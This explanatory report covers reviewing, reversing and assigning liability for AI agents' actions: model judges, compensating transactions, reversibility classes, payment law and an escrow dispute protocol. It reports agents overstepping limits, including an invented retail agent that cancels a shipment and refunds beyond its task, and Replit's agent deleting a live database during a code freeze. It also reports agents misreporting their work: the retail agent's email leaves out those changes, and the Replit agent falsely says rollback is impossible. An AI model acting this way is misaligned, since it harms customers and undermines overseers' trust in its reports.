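*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compared a model judge with people on 80 computer tasks and found 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.82. In all five disagreements, the model rejected work that the people had passed. Such a judge would protect a customer but might cost a supplier its fee for good work.

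Longer and less specific questions are harder for models to answer. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested three models on 200 cases from coding agents, each labelled by three people. The models agreed strongly with the people on specific questions, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log. Many challenges to an agent's work raise this question about instructions, though newer models may answer it better.

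High agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies agents that handle transactions, points out that most research measures whether a judge ranks work as a human would, not what the judge misses. If 95 of 100 outcomes are fine, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time, but it catches none of the faults and its kappa is 0.

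Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

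*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly estimates that a panel of ten models is worth about 3.5 independent judges, even when its vote is unanimous. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of model built to make decisions. The study can't separate the possible causes, which include unwritten conventions and disagreement among the human raters, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the human label is debatable.

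Shared errors are a particular problem when one model judges another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges were, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Some judges also significantly overrated models from their own provider. A company should therefore choose a reviewing model from a different provider than the agent's, though this only partly solves the problem.

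Du and colleagues built a more careful system, which uses a model to review sellers' appeals. The model must tie each conclusion to a specific check, and it requests more information if nobody has done a critical check. In the developers' own evaluation of live use, the system matched the human reviewer in 132 of 136 cases and never reinstated a seller whom the human kept blocked. The published figures imply that it would have rejected one seller whom the human reinstated, an error that matters much less to a platform worried about fraud than to the seller.

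For now, models are best used to search the record for possible faults and point to the relevant entries, while a person makes the decision. That person should look at the evidence before reading the model's conclusion. A model could settle simple factual challenges alone if the customer can ask for a human afterwards.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much of an AI system's work people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

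### Running the agent again

The retailer could also give the agent the same request again on a copy of the order system. If the second run changes the address and leaves the shipment alone, this shows only that the agent doesn't always do the same thing. It doesn't prove that the first run was wrong, because different results can both be good, as with two reports on the same subject. If the second run also cancels the shipment, the cancellation could still be wrong, because the agent may be repeating a fault.

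*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* explains how much can be learned from *predictive multiplicity*, where several models that fit the data equally well reach different decisions about the same person. Suppose 7 of 10 such models approve a loan application and 3 refuse it. If approval is correct, 30% of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 70% are. A bank that picked one of these models at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of getting this case wrong. The applicant has a good argument for a review, but still doesn't know which decision is correct.

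Similar reasoning applies to repeated runs of an agent when only one outcome can be right. An agent that cancels the shipment once in twenty runs probably has a different problem from one that cancels it fifteen times. Repeated runs mainly help the reviewer find the cause. The reviewer can decide the customer's case from the first run alone, because that run exceeded the agent's authority regardless of what happens in the others.

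### What a ruling contains

Akhtar and Freeman warn that a one-click approval leaves no record of what the reviewer checked. A ruling should let an outsider follow the decision from the question to the result. It has to identify the actions in dispute, the standard and its version, the evidence, the reasons, and the people who decided. It should also name any model they used, list any evidence the reviewer couldn't get, and explain whether that evidence could have changed the result.

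In the invented case, the retailer has assigned two reviewers because one criterion, whether the email was accurate, depends on judgement.

| Part | Text of the invented ruling |
|---|---|
| Case | C-204, order 5520, actions A-1041 to A-1044. The customer objected on 4 March at 08:20. We decided the case on 4 March at 15:30. |
| Questions | Did the agent have authority to cancel the shipment and refund $240? Did its email tell the customer accurately what had changed? |
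| Standard | Address-change policy 4, in force on 3 March. The agent may change the address and send one confirmation email. The order must stay active, and the email must tell the customer accurately what changed. |
| Evidence | The customer's request and challenge, the four action records, the warehouse and payment records, the authorisation log and the email. |
| Evidence not available | The address-change tool's response to the agent, which the retailer doesn't store. It might explain why the agent cancelled the shipment, but it could not have authorised the cancellation. |
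| Findings | The customer asked only for a new address. The agent changed it correctly, then cancelled the shipment and issued the refund. Neither action was within its task, and nobody approved them. The email mentioned only the address. |
| Decision | We overturn the cancellation and the refund. The address change stands. The email did not meet the standard, because it left out two changes that mattered to the customer. |
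| Dissent | Reviewer 2 agrees about the cancellation and the refund but would accept the email, because every statement in it was true. Under the retailer's rules, Reviewer 1 decides when the two disagree. |
| Reviewers | Two members of the customer relations team. Neither works on the agent or reports to anyone who does. They did not use an AI model. |
| Next step | The warehouse keeps the goods on hold. The fulfilment manager must propose a repair to the customer by noon on 5 March. The customer can ask the head of customer relations for a further review. |

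The missing tool response does not affect this result. If the retailer had lost the authorisation log instead, the reviewers couldn't have established that nobody approved the cancellation. In that case, they should say so openly and apply the presumption in the customer's favour.

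## Undoing or repairing the outcome

The reviewers in the invented case overturned the cancellation and the refund, and the fulfilment manager now has until noon on 5 March to propose a repair. Simply reversing everything the agent did would charge the customer's card without permission and send the parcel to an address they no longer want.

### Restoring, offsetting and paying

The simplest repair is to restore the earlier state, for example by putting back the old version of a file. Where that's impossible, the principal can take a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets an earlier one. For example, a retailer can send a correction to an email it can't unsend. Some harm may still remain, such as the extra money a customer spent on an urgent replacement. Only payment can remedy that, though who should pay is a separate question.

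Restoring the earlier state can erase changes made after the mistake. Suppose an agent wrongly cuts the price of a lamp and 30 customers buy one. Restoring the shop's database to its state before the cut would erase the 30 orders, but the shop can keep them by raising the price again as a new change, which is called compensation. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a paper on databases, calls transactions like these orders *dependent transactions* because they used data that the mistaken one wrote. Compensation is meant to leave them intact, but it guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the mistake.

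### The saga pattern

A database normally treats a job as all or nothing. Either every change takes effect or the database discards them all, and other jobs may have to wait for the data in the meantime. This works badly for jobs that take hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long job into smaller transactions that each finish separately. A programmer writes a compensating transaction for each step. If the job has completed j steps and can't continue, the system runs:

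T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Here T₁ is the first step and C₁ is the transaction that compensates for it. The reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. A program that opened an account and then paid money into it has to take the money out before closing the account.

Sagas suit agents because an agent's steps often take place in different companies' systems, and no single database can roll them all back. But the pattern is designed for jobs that failed and should be undone completely. In a dispute, the agent has usually finished the job, and the reviewer may have found fault with only some of the steps.

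### Working the invented case backwards

| Action, latest first | Mechanical reversal | Sensible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Email | None, because nobody can unsend it | Send a correction that mentions the cancellation and the refund |
| $240 refund | Charge the card $240 | Charge $240 only if the customer agrees |
| Cancelled shipment | Reinstate it | Reinstate it if the customer still wants the goods |
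| New address | Put back the old address | Keep the new one, because the customer asked for it |

The customer must have a choice about the middle two rows, because they wanted the goods on 3 March but may have bought them elsewhere since. Charging the card without asking would be another unauthorised payment, this time at the customer's expense.

The reverse order is also wrong here, because the retailer would charge the customer the $240 before reinstating the shipment. If the warehouse had already sold the goods, the customer would have paid for nothing. The manager should first confirm that the warehouse still has the goods, then send the customer the correction and ask whether they still want them. If they do, the retailer charges the card and releases the parcel. Otherwise, it leaves the refund in place and puts the goods back on the shelf.

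The new charge could also go wrong if the connection drops before the retailer receives a reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that blindly retrying can create a duplicate charge, because the payment provider may have acted on the first request. The retailer has to check the provider's records before it tries again. Many providers also accept a unique reference with each request and ignore a repeat that carries the same one. This protection can fail if an agent restarts from a saved state and writes a slightly different request, which the provider then treats as new.

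Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose a rollback rule that undoes the earliest action that conflicts with what the user wants, along with everything after it, and keeps everything before it. The rule gets the invented case right only because the address change came first. If the agent had cancelled the shipment first, the rule would have undone both actions. Zhai and colleagues designed it for users who change their minds while the agent is still working, when the later steps often build on the one that no longer fits. After a ruling on each action, the retailer can repair each one separately.

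A repair needs acceptance criteria just as the original task did. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu et al., 2026) presents TaskVM, a prototype for agents that operate applications through the screen. The user specifies what must change and what must stay the same, and a separate model checks both against new screenshots. Before a rollback, TaskVM shows the user which steps it will restore and which effects it can't offset automatically. It restored the protected state in 4 of 6 trials, while two ordinary agents restored it in none of 8. Those agents had no restore command, so the comparison mainly shows that developers need to build one.

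In the invented example, the repair must make the order active and leave one charge of $240 on the card. It must not change the new address or the customer's other orders. A staff member should confirm all of this in the order and payment systems instead of relying on the agent's report.

### Classifying actions before they happen

Some of this work is avoidable if the company knows in advance which actions it can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples in the last column apply the classes to the invented case:

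| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act alone | Read the order |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify | Change the address before the courier receives it |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Cancel the shipment while the warehouse can still reinstate it |
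| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Refund $240, since charging it again takes the customer's consent |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Never act alone | Email the customer |

R1 has three strict conditions. The company must have saved the full earlier state, the principal must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A good log may meet only the first condition.

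The class depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. Cancelling a shipment moves from R2 to R3 or worse once the goods are back on the shelf and another customer can buy them. The software assigns R4 to any tool that it doesn't recognise and has no trusted description of.

The software that comes with the paper has a simpler default than the suggested policy. It requires a person's approval before any R2, R3 or R4 action and leaves existing permissions in force for R0 and R1. This default would have stopped the retailer's agent before it cancelled anything. It would also stop the agent before every routine confirmation email, because Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended message to an outsider as R4.

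Zhai and colleagues instead call a sent email compensable, because a correction can follow it. The right class depends on the harm. A correction can clear up a misunderstanding about an order, but it can't make a stranger forget someone's medical details. For routine confirmations, the retailer could have the order system send a fixed template, so the agent never writes to the customer directly.

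Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often such a gate would interrupt people by applying it to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They used a version that also checks for data leaks. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. Of the 770 of these runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without one. People who face that many requests may start approving them without reading.

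In 29 runs, an attacker had manipulated the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The gate would have asked about all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have asked about 18. The other 11 were requests to websites, which the gate treats as possible leaks.

The labels are less certain than the table suggests. The project's registry covers 536 tools, and Sufi reviewed 150 of them with help from an AI model. He rated 148, matched the registry on only 75, and chose a higher class for 67. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see the change. A company should therefore work out the classes for its own tools and systems.

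### When undo destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common ways of undoing an action work. In one test, an agent edited a text file and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the person's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When the person had changed the same line as the agent, the merge program left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

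Undo commands caused similar losses elsewhere. In Git, which records versions of code, a command to go back one version removed a colleague's later change from the branch and left the agent's change in place. In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have passed.

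The result can even depend on the browser. When the researchers closed a tab with unsent text in a plain text box and then reopened the tab, Chromium and Firefox restored the text but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich text editor, the kind with formatting buttons.

The researchers chose these small tests on invented data to probe particular claims, so the results show how undo can fail but not how often. The retailer can still learn from them. If the customer had corrected the flat number on 4 March, restoring the whole order from a copy made on 3 March would erase the correction. The manager should change only the shipment's status.

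### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, adapt the saga pattern to agents, whose steps nobody knows in advance. Developers can add RAC to an existing agent, and it then works like this:

1. RAC logs each tool call as pending before it runs, then marks it as completed or failed.
2. If a call fails for a reason that looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again.
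3. If that doesn't help, RAC asks a language model to find an alternative tool.
4. If that also fails, RAC uses the log to work back through the completed calls in reverse. For "book flight" it looks up the compensating tool, "cancel flight", fills in the confirmation number from the original booking and runs it.
5. RAC gives the agent a summary, so that its next decision takes the rollback into account.

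Developers can list the compensating tools in the agent's settings or in the tool descriptions. If they haven't, RAC uses a language model to look for one. If the model finds none, RAC treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a "print" command, which has no "unprint" counterpart. An agent that raised an error every time it printed something would be useless.

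In the invented case, RAC might not start at all, because no tool call failed. But suppose a developer has added a check for errors of meaning, and it catches the cancellation. RAC looks for a tool that unsends an email, finds none, and skips the email on the assumption that it is harmless. It then charges the customer $240, reinstates the shipment and restores the old address. RAC has followed its rules, but the customer has an unauthorised charge and a parcel going to the wrong address, and the misleading email has not been corrected.

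Only the skipped email results from the assumption that an action with no known remedy has no effect. The assumption is harmless for printing. But an action that nobody can reverse, such as deleting data without a backup, is also unlikely to have a compensating tool, so the assumption is most likely to be wrong when the damage is worst.

Waghmare and Sufi's default of treating unknown tools as irreversible is safer but causes more interruptions. A compromise would be to let the tool run and list it in the rollback report as "effect unknown, not compensated". A person reading the report could quickly dismiss a print command and would notice an email. Perera and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest letting users decide or asking a language model whether a tool has side effects.

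The wrong charge and the old address have a different cause. RAC rolls back everything, which makes sense when a trip has fallen through but not when a ruling leaves some actions in place. A compensating action can also fail. In the published algorithm, the rollback then stops and reports an error to the user, so someone has to deal with whatever has not been undone.

RAC did well on the simpler tests. On simulated retail tasks, agents succeeded in 100% of runs with RAC and 90% without it, although a run could also count as a success if the agent declined the task and left no unwanted changes. In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and the ordinary agents in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed all three. Three runs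 are too few to rank the models, but using a stronger model evidently didn't make the rollback dependable.

### Whether a way back exists

Few researchers have worked on rollback for agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27, or 6%, described any rollback mechanism. None reported how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeded, or what resources it required.

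The 27 also include three different things: correcting the agent's own stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. The retailer's customer needs the last of these, which Ding and colleagues say is rarer still. The survey isn't exhaustive, and companies may have recovery tools that no paper describes. But many of the searches targeted rollback and related subjects, which should have raised the figure.

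An agent's action may be reversible even when the agent says it isn't. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit, a coding platform, had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back.

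Vanlightly describes another case from about the same time, in which Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, lost a user's files. The agent tried to create a folder and didn't notice the command had failed. It then moved the files one by one to the folder that didn't exist, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse this, the agent looked for the files in a place they had never been.

Both agents are now old, and newer ones may recover better. But even a capable agent is likely to struggle to repair what it did if it has misunderstood what that was. The company should stop the agent, ask whoever runs the affected system about backups and earlier versions, and try any safe recovery method before telling the customer that something is gone.

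Another approach is to delay the effects that are hardest to undo. *Cordon* (2026) holds back external effects, such as emails, until the software has checked the whole task against the user's request, the agent's authority and the company's policy. If the check fails, the effects never leave the system. In the invented case, the check would have found a cancellation and a refund although the user had asked for an address change, and the warehouse would not have been notified of either. This is harder when the agent needs a real reply before it can continue, such as a confirmed flight time before it books a hotel. Once an effect has left the system, *Cordon* also has to rely on audit and compensation.

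### Correcting a document

Some errors in a report can't be fixed by reversing a tool call. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the approximately A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid it for a report. The report cited academic work that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte supplied a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI tool. The government department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

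The refund compensated the client for poor work, and the correction helped people who might rely on the report, but neither showed whether the recommendations were sound. If a reference turns out to be invented, deleting it while keeping the conclusions that depended on it would make the report look better but no more reliable. Someone has to find each of those conclusions and decide whether the remaining evidence is enough to support it.

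A corrected document should carry a date and a list of the changes, including any conclusions that are now weaker. The old version should remain available with a clear warning, as with a corrected log entry. If the publisher replaces the file without notice, people who have already downloaded it will go on using the faulty version.

### Reaching people who relied on the result

A company first has to find out who received the wrong result. Email logs and download records can show some of the recipients, and the action record should show which other systems received the data. In the invented case, the cancellation may have reached the courier and the accounts department, and a loyalty scheme may have removed the customer's points.

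The company should first contact the people who are about to act on the faulty report. A client who plans to sign a contract tomorrow based on it needs a phone call today, while someone who read it last year can wait for an email. The company should tell readers what was wrong, what the correct information is, and which decisions they may need to check, because a reader who is told only that the report has been updated may not realize that an error on page 12 affected their budget.

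Correcting the original record may not correct everything based on it. Ding and colleagues found that when an agent's software replaces a stored fact, it rarely re-examines the summaries and commitments based on the old one. The retailer's agent might have noted that the customer "cancelled an order in March", and a later agent might use that note to refuse the customer a discount. Staff therefore have to search for copies and summaries as well as correct the order itself.

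Some people will be impossible to identify, such as readers of a public web page. A prominent notice on the same page is the best substitute for contacting them directly. Broad notices can alarm people whom the error didn't affect, so the notice should make clear who needs to act.

### Finding others harmed by the same fault

The customer who complained is unlikely to be the only one affected. Others may have assumed they pressed the wrong button, or may not have noticed yet. The retailer can search for them before it understands why the agent cancelled the shipment, because the action records already show what to look for.

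Suppose the agent has handled 9,000 address changes since its last update. Staff search for address change requests that also led to a cancellation or refund, and find 46. In 12 of these, the customer had also asked for the cancellation or refund, which leaves 34 people to contact. Staff then check requests from before the update, in case the fault is older.

The agent's log may have gaps, so staff should also check the systems it acted on. For example, they can search the warehouse system for cancellations that neither a customer nor an employee requested. If the fault lies in the data the agent used, they should instead look for every case that relied on that data. If a courier's file wrongly lists parcels as delivered, everyone whose refund decision relied on that file is at risk, whatever the agent then did.

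Both searches find only failures that resemble the known one. To look for others, staff can check a random sample of the cases that seem fine. If they check 300 and find nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no failures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Among 9,000 requests, that could mean up to 90 affected customers. A larger sample narrows the range, and if the harm is serious, it may be worth checking every case.

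If a retailer waits for complaints, it mainly helps customers who notice problems and have time to argue, even though it already holds the records that would identify the rest. It may prefer to wait because searching those records costs money and the results might encourage claims. Waiting is reasonable for a loss of a few cents.

The retailer should give each of the 34 customers the same choice as the customer who complained, rather than repair every order automatically, because some will have bought the goods elsewhere and be happy with the refund. It should also repair a few orders and check the results before it changes the others, since a mistake in the repair would harm the same people twice.

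## Deciding who bears the loss

Someone may lose money even after a good repair. In an invented example, a shopper tells an AI agent to buy black running shoes in size 9 for no more than $120. The agent buys a pair in the right colour and size but pays $180. The shop charged its usual price, sent what the agent ordered, and doesn't accept returns. The shopper, the shop, the bank or the company that provides the agent has to bear the loss.

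Each party has a reasonable argument for not bearing the loss. According to a law-firm article on loss allocation on the legal website Mondaq, they might argue that the shopper never approved the price, the shop received a valid order through a normal channel, and the bank processed a valid card. The agent's provider may reply that the shopper's settings allowed the purchase. The article calls such purchases "misauthorized" because the shopper authorised the agent to buy something, but not to make this purchase.

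### How a chargeback works

A *chargeback* reverses a card payment through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. It usually works like this:

1. The shopper disputes the payment with the bank that issued their card.
2. If the bank thinks the claim is valid, it credits the shopper and reclaims the money through the network.
3. The shop's bank takes the money from the shop.
4. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as the order and proof of delivery. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides under its own rules.

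A successful chargeback moves the loss to the shop, even if the shop did nothing wrong. Payment processors may also penalise or drop shops with too many chargebacks, according to a law firm's overview of agent payments on Mondaq.

The bank can choose to refund a customer even when the law doesn't require it to, but the customer can insist only on what the law or the card agreement provides.

### US law when an agent exceeds its authority

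The shopper's rights depend on how the agent paid. In the US, Regulation E limits what consumers lose to unauthorised debit card payments and most other unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. But under the definition in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

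The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for these rules, publishes official commentary on them. Its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* makes the consumer "fully liable" for transfers by someone, such as a family member or co-worker, who exceeds the authority the consumer gave them.

An AI agent is not a family member, and the rule refers to a "person". The overview on Mondaq nevertheless treats it as largely settled that someone who hands their credentials to an AI agent is responsible for what it does with them. A court would probably agree, since the bank can't see what the shopper told the agent. But the overview cites no ruling about an AI agent, so "largely settled" may be too confident.

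A shopper who paid by debit card also can't use Regulation E to complain about the goods. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* lists the errors that Regulation E covers, such as unauthorised transfers, incorrect transfers and calculation mistakes, and none of them involves goods that differ from what the buyer agreed to.

Regulation Z covers credit cards. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Apparent authority roughly means that the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable for others to believe the person could use the card. As with debit cards, a cardholder who lets someone use the card is liable for any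 use that goes beyond what the cardholder allowed.

A cardholder therefore owes nothing when a thief types the stolen card number into a website, because under the commentary even the $50 doesn't apply if nobody presented the card or otherwise identified the user, but the shopper who set up a shopping agent owes the full $180.

Credit cards do offer a second way to object. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* lets a consumer dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The consumer must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. In the meantime, the consumer can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report it as overdue. An issuer that doesn't follow the procedure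 generally has to credit the money.

This right would clearly help if the shop had sent size 6. It helps much less with the agent's mistake, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. The shopper could refuse the parcel and argue that they never accepted the shoes, but the CFPB's example of a refusal involves goods that didn't match the contract. Complaints about the quality of accepted goods don't qualify either. The overview on Mondaq predicts that some consumers will present a purchase they merely dislike as a delivery failure, and that merchants will bear the loss when those claims succeed.

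Regulation Z also lets cardholders take a claim against a merchant to the card issuer. But they must first have tried to resolve it with the merchant, and distance limits usually apply. The shopper in the example has no obvious claim against the shop.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that every US state has adopted in nearly identical form, is the main law for payments by businesses and for all wire transfers. According to the overview on Mondaq, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code that must accompany every payment order. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the customer generally has to honour the order even if nobody authorised it. If a firm's agent used the correct code to send $40,000 to the wrong supplier, the firm would have to recover the money from the supplier or the agent's provider.

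| How the agent paid | Main US rule | If the agent exceeds its authority | Another way to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card or consumer bank transfer | Regulation E | The consumer pays, unless they had told the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers | None under this rule for unwanted goods |
| Credit card | Regulation Z | The cardholder pays, unless they had told the issuer to stop accepting the agent's purchases | A dispute over goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
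| Business payment or wire transfer | UCC Article 4A | The customer generally pays if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | A claim against the recipient or the agent's provider |

A shopper who discovers the $180 charge should immediately tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission to use the card. This won't undo the purchase, but it should protect the shopper if the agent buys anything else.

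### The claim against the agent's provider

The shopper may have a better claim against the company that provides the agent. The overview on Mondaq treats this dispute separately from the one with the bank, because the payment rules don't cover it. A court would have to look at what the shopper said, what the agent understood, and what records exist.

In the invented example, the shopper set a clear limit of $120, so the provider would have trouble explaining the purchase. Deciding who should pay is harder when the instructions don't cover the problem. The overview describes an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as the user specified, but with only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition of the request. The provider could reply that the passenger set no minimum connection time.

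A provider could avoid many of these disputes by having users approve the details and the merchant's terms before any purchase that is unusual, expensive or impossible to return.

The provider should normally pay when an agent breaks an explicit instruction. Unlike the user, the provider can test the agent, correct the fault for every user, and include the cost of occasional mistakes in its price. The case for making the provider pay is much weaker if the user asked only for "nice shoes" and dislikes the colour, because no agent could reliably prevent that complaint.

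This argument doesn't give the shopper an enforceable right, and the provider's terms may limit what it owes. Businesses can negotiate better terms. Another law-firm article on Mondaq suggests that they check who is responsible if an agent exceeds its instructions or an attacker takes control of it, whether they can obtain the agent's logs, and whether their insurance covers the loss. Large merchants may also be able to make an agent's provider cover disputed orders, but a small shop probably lacks the bargaining power.

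### What the card networks require and offer

Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance on agent payments. According to the overview on Mondaq, Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, apply limits that match it, and keep records of each transaction. A provider that complies should avoid fines from the network, but a user can still sue it for breach of contract. In the shoe dispute, the stored instruction would prove the $120 limit.

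American Express went further in April 2026 by promising to cover some mistakes made by shopping agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits the cover to US credit cards that the company issues itself. The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent it the purchase intent that the customer authenticated. The customer must first start a return with the merchant where possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused.

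The shopper with the $120 limit could probably claim under these terms, because the purchase clearly departed from the recorded instruction. A shopper who asked for the "best" shoes might not be able to, since American Express may refuse claims where the intent is subjective or impossible to verify. The cover therefore works best for buyers who set acceptance criteria that can be checked. It adds to the ordinary dispute process, so a shopper whose claim is refused may still be able to dispute the charge.

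An American Express executive told This Week in Fintech that the company stores the customer's intent and uses it when deciding whether to approve a transaction. This check could stop a $180 purchase before it happens. American Express also treats an agent that makes a mistake differently from one under an attacker's control. Musat reports in The Paypers, a payments news site, that the company would handle a purchase by an attacker-controlled agent as fraud.

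American Express launched the cover before it had finished its specifications for registering agents, although registration is a condition of cover. It also reserved the right to change the terms at any time. The cover cost it little at first because, as Fortune (2026) reported, relatively few people were using agents to buy things.

Low use is also a reason to be cautious about warnings of a wave of disputes. The article on Mondaq cites a report by Signifyd, which sells fraud and chargeback protection to online shops. Signifyd says AI-driven card-testing attacks, which try stolen card numbers to see which ones work, rose 175% in the first four months of 2026 from a year earlier. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how often an honest agent buys the wrong thing. Law firms also sell advice on this subject, and they mostly argue from hypothetical purchases, such as an unwanted pair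 of shoes.

### Paid work held in escrow

When a company hires another firm's agent to do a job, the two sides can put the payment in *escrow*, where a third party holds it until the buyer accepts the work or someone decides a dispute over it. The supplier knows that the money exists, and a buyer who wins the dispute doesn't have to recover it from a supplier who has already spent it.

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP) describes such an arrangement in detail. Its author, Stone, works for SwarmSync.AI, which would publish the list of approved arbitrators. ADRP is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and is not an IETF standard. Stone sought standard status for the first version, from April 2026, but seeks only "Informational" status for the current revision, dated 4 September 2026. Kotecha's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025) describes a similar protocol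 for a different vendor, but its draft was set to expire on 17 April 2026.

For now, ADRP covers only US businesses. It separates disputes that a program can decide from those that need judgement. A program can check whether someone altered the agent's log, whether the agent's permission had expired, or whether it went beyond the written limits of its task. Arbitrators decide whether the work was good enough, whether the instructions were ambiguous, or whether a report that meets every written requirement is still useless for the buyer's purpose.

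The boundary between the two kinds depends on how precisely the parties wrote their acceptance criteria. Stone claims that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, involve ambiguous specifications. The draft cites only the service's website, so the number is hard to assess.

A dispute passes through these states:

1. *Filed.* The buyer or supplier submits a claim and pays a fee. An agent may flag a problem beforehand, but only its principal can file.
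2. *Assigned.* The system selects arbitrators.
3. *Evidence open.* Both sides submit files.
4. *Under review.* The arbitrators consider the case.
5. *Ruled.* The arbitrators sign a ruling to pay the supplier, refund the buyer or split the money.
6. *Settled.* The escrow service pays out.

A case can also end early if the filer withdraws it or a deadline passes. The escrow service holds the money until the case ends.

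The ruling leaves the agent's original log unchanged and includes the last digest of the log's hash chain, which shows which log the arbitrators ruled on. The escrow service follows the latest valid ruling, so if an appeal succeeds, the new ruling takes precedence over the old one. All the documents remain available. A ruling stays valid if the arbitrator later loses their accreditation, provided they had it when they signed.

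This design lets an outsider check that an authorised arbitrator signed the ruling and that the payment follows from it, but not whether the ruling was right. The signed ruling includes only a digest of the arbitrators' reasons, so the parties need to receive and keep the full text.

### The numbers for an $800 job

Suppose a company pays $800 for a market report by another firm's agent and finds half of it unusable. The job falls into ADRP's middle tier, which covers jobs worth up to $1,000. The buyer has 72 hours to object and pays a 10% filing fee, or $80. A panel of AI arbitrators then has four hours to decide.

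| Result | Buyer gets back | Supplier receives | Buyer forfeits from the $80 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer wins in full | $800 | $0 | $0 |
| The ruling splits the money 30/70 | $240 | $560 | Probably $40 |
| The buyer loses but brought new evidence | $0 | $800 | $40 |
| The buyer loses with a frivolous claim | $0 | $800 | $80 |

The "probably" comes from an example in the draft, in which an agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, for a buyer who wanted Portland, Oregon. The instructions didn't name a state, so the arbitrators return $175 to the buyer and give the seller $75. The buyer also loses half of the $25 fee, despite winning most of the money. Under the same approach, the buyer of the report would receive $240 but be only $200 better off.

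The arbitrators also receive 2% of the job's value, here $16, from the losing side's money. Stone doesn't explain which side counts as the loser when a ruling splits the payment, so the table omits this fee.

Either side can appeal within 12 hours for a fee of $120, and a larger panel then makes a final decision. If the ruling arrives at 7 p.m., a small business could lose its right to appeal before anyone comes to work.

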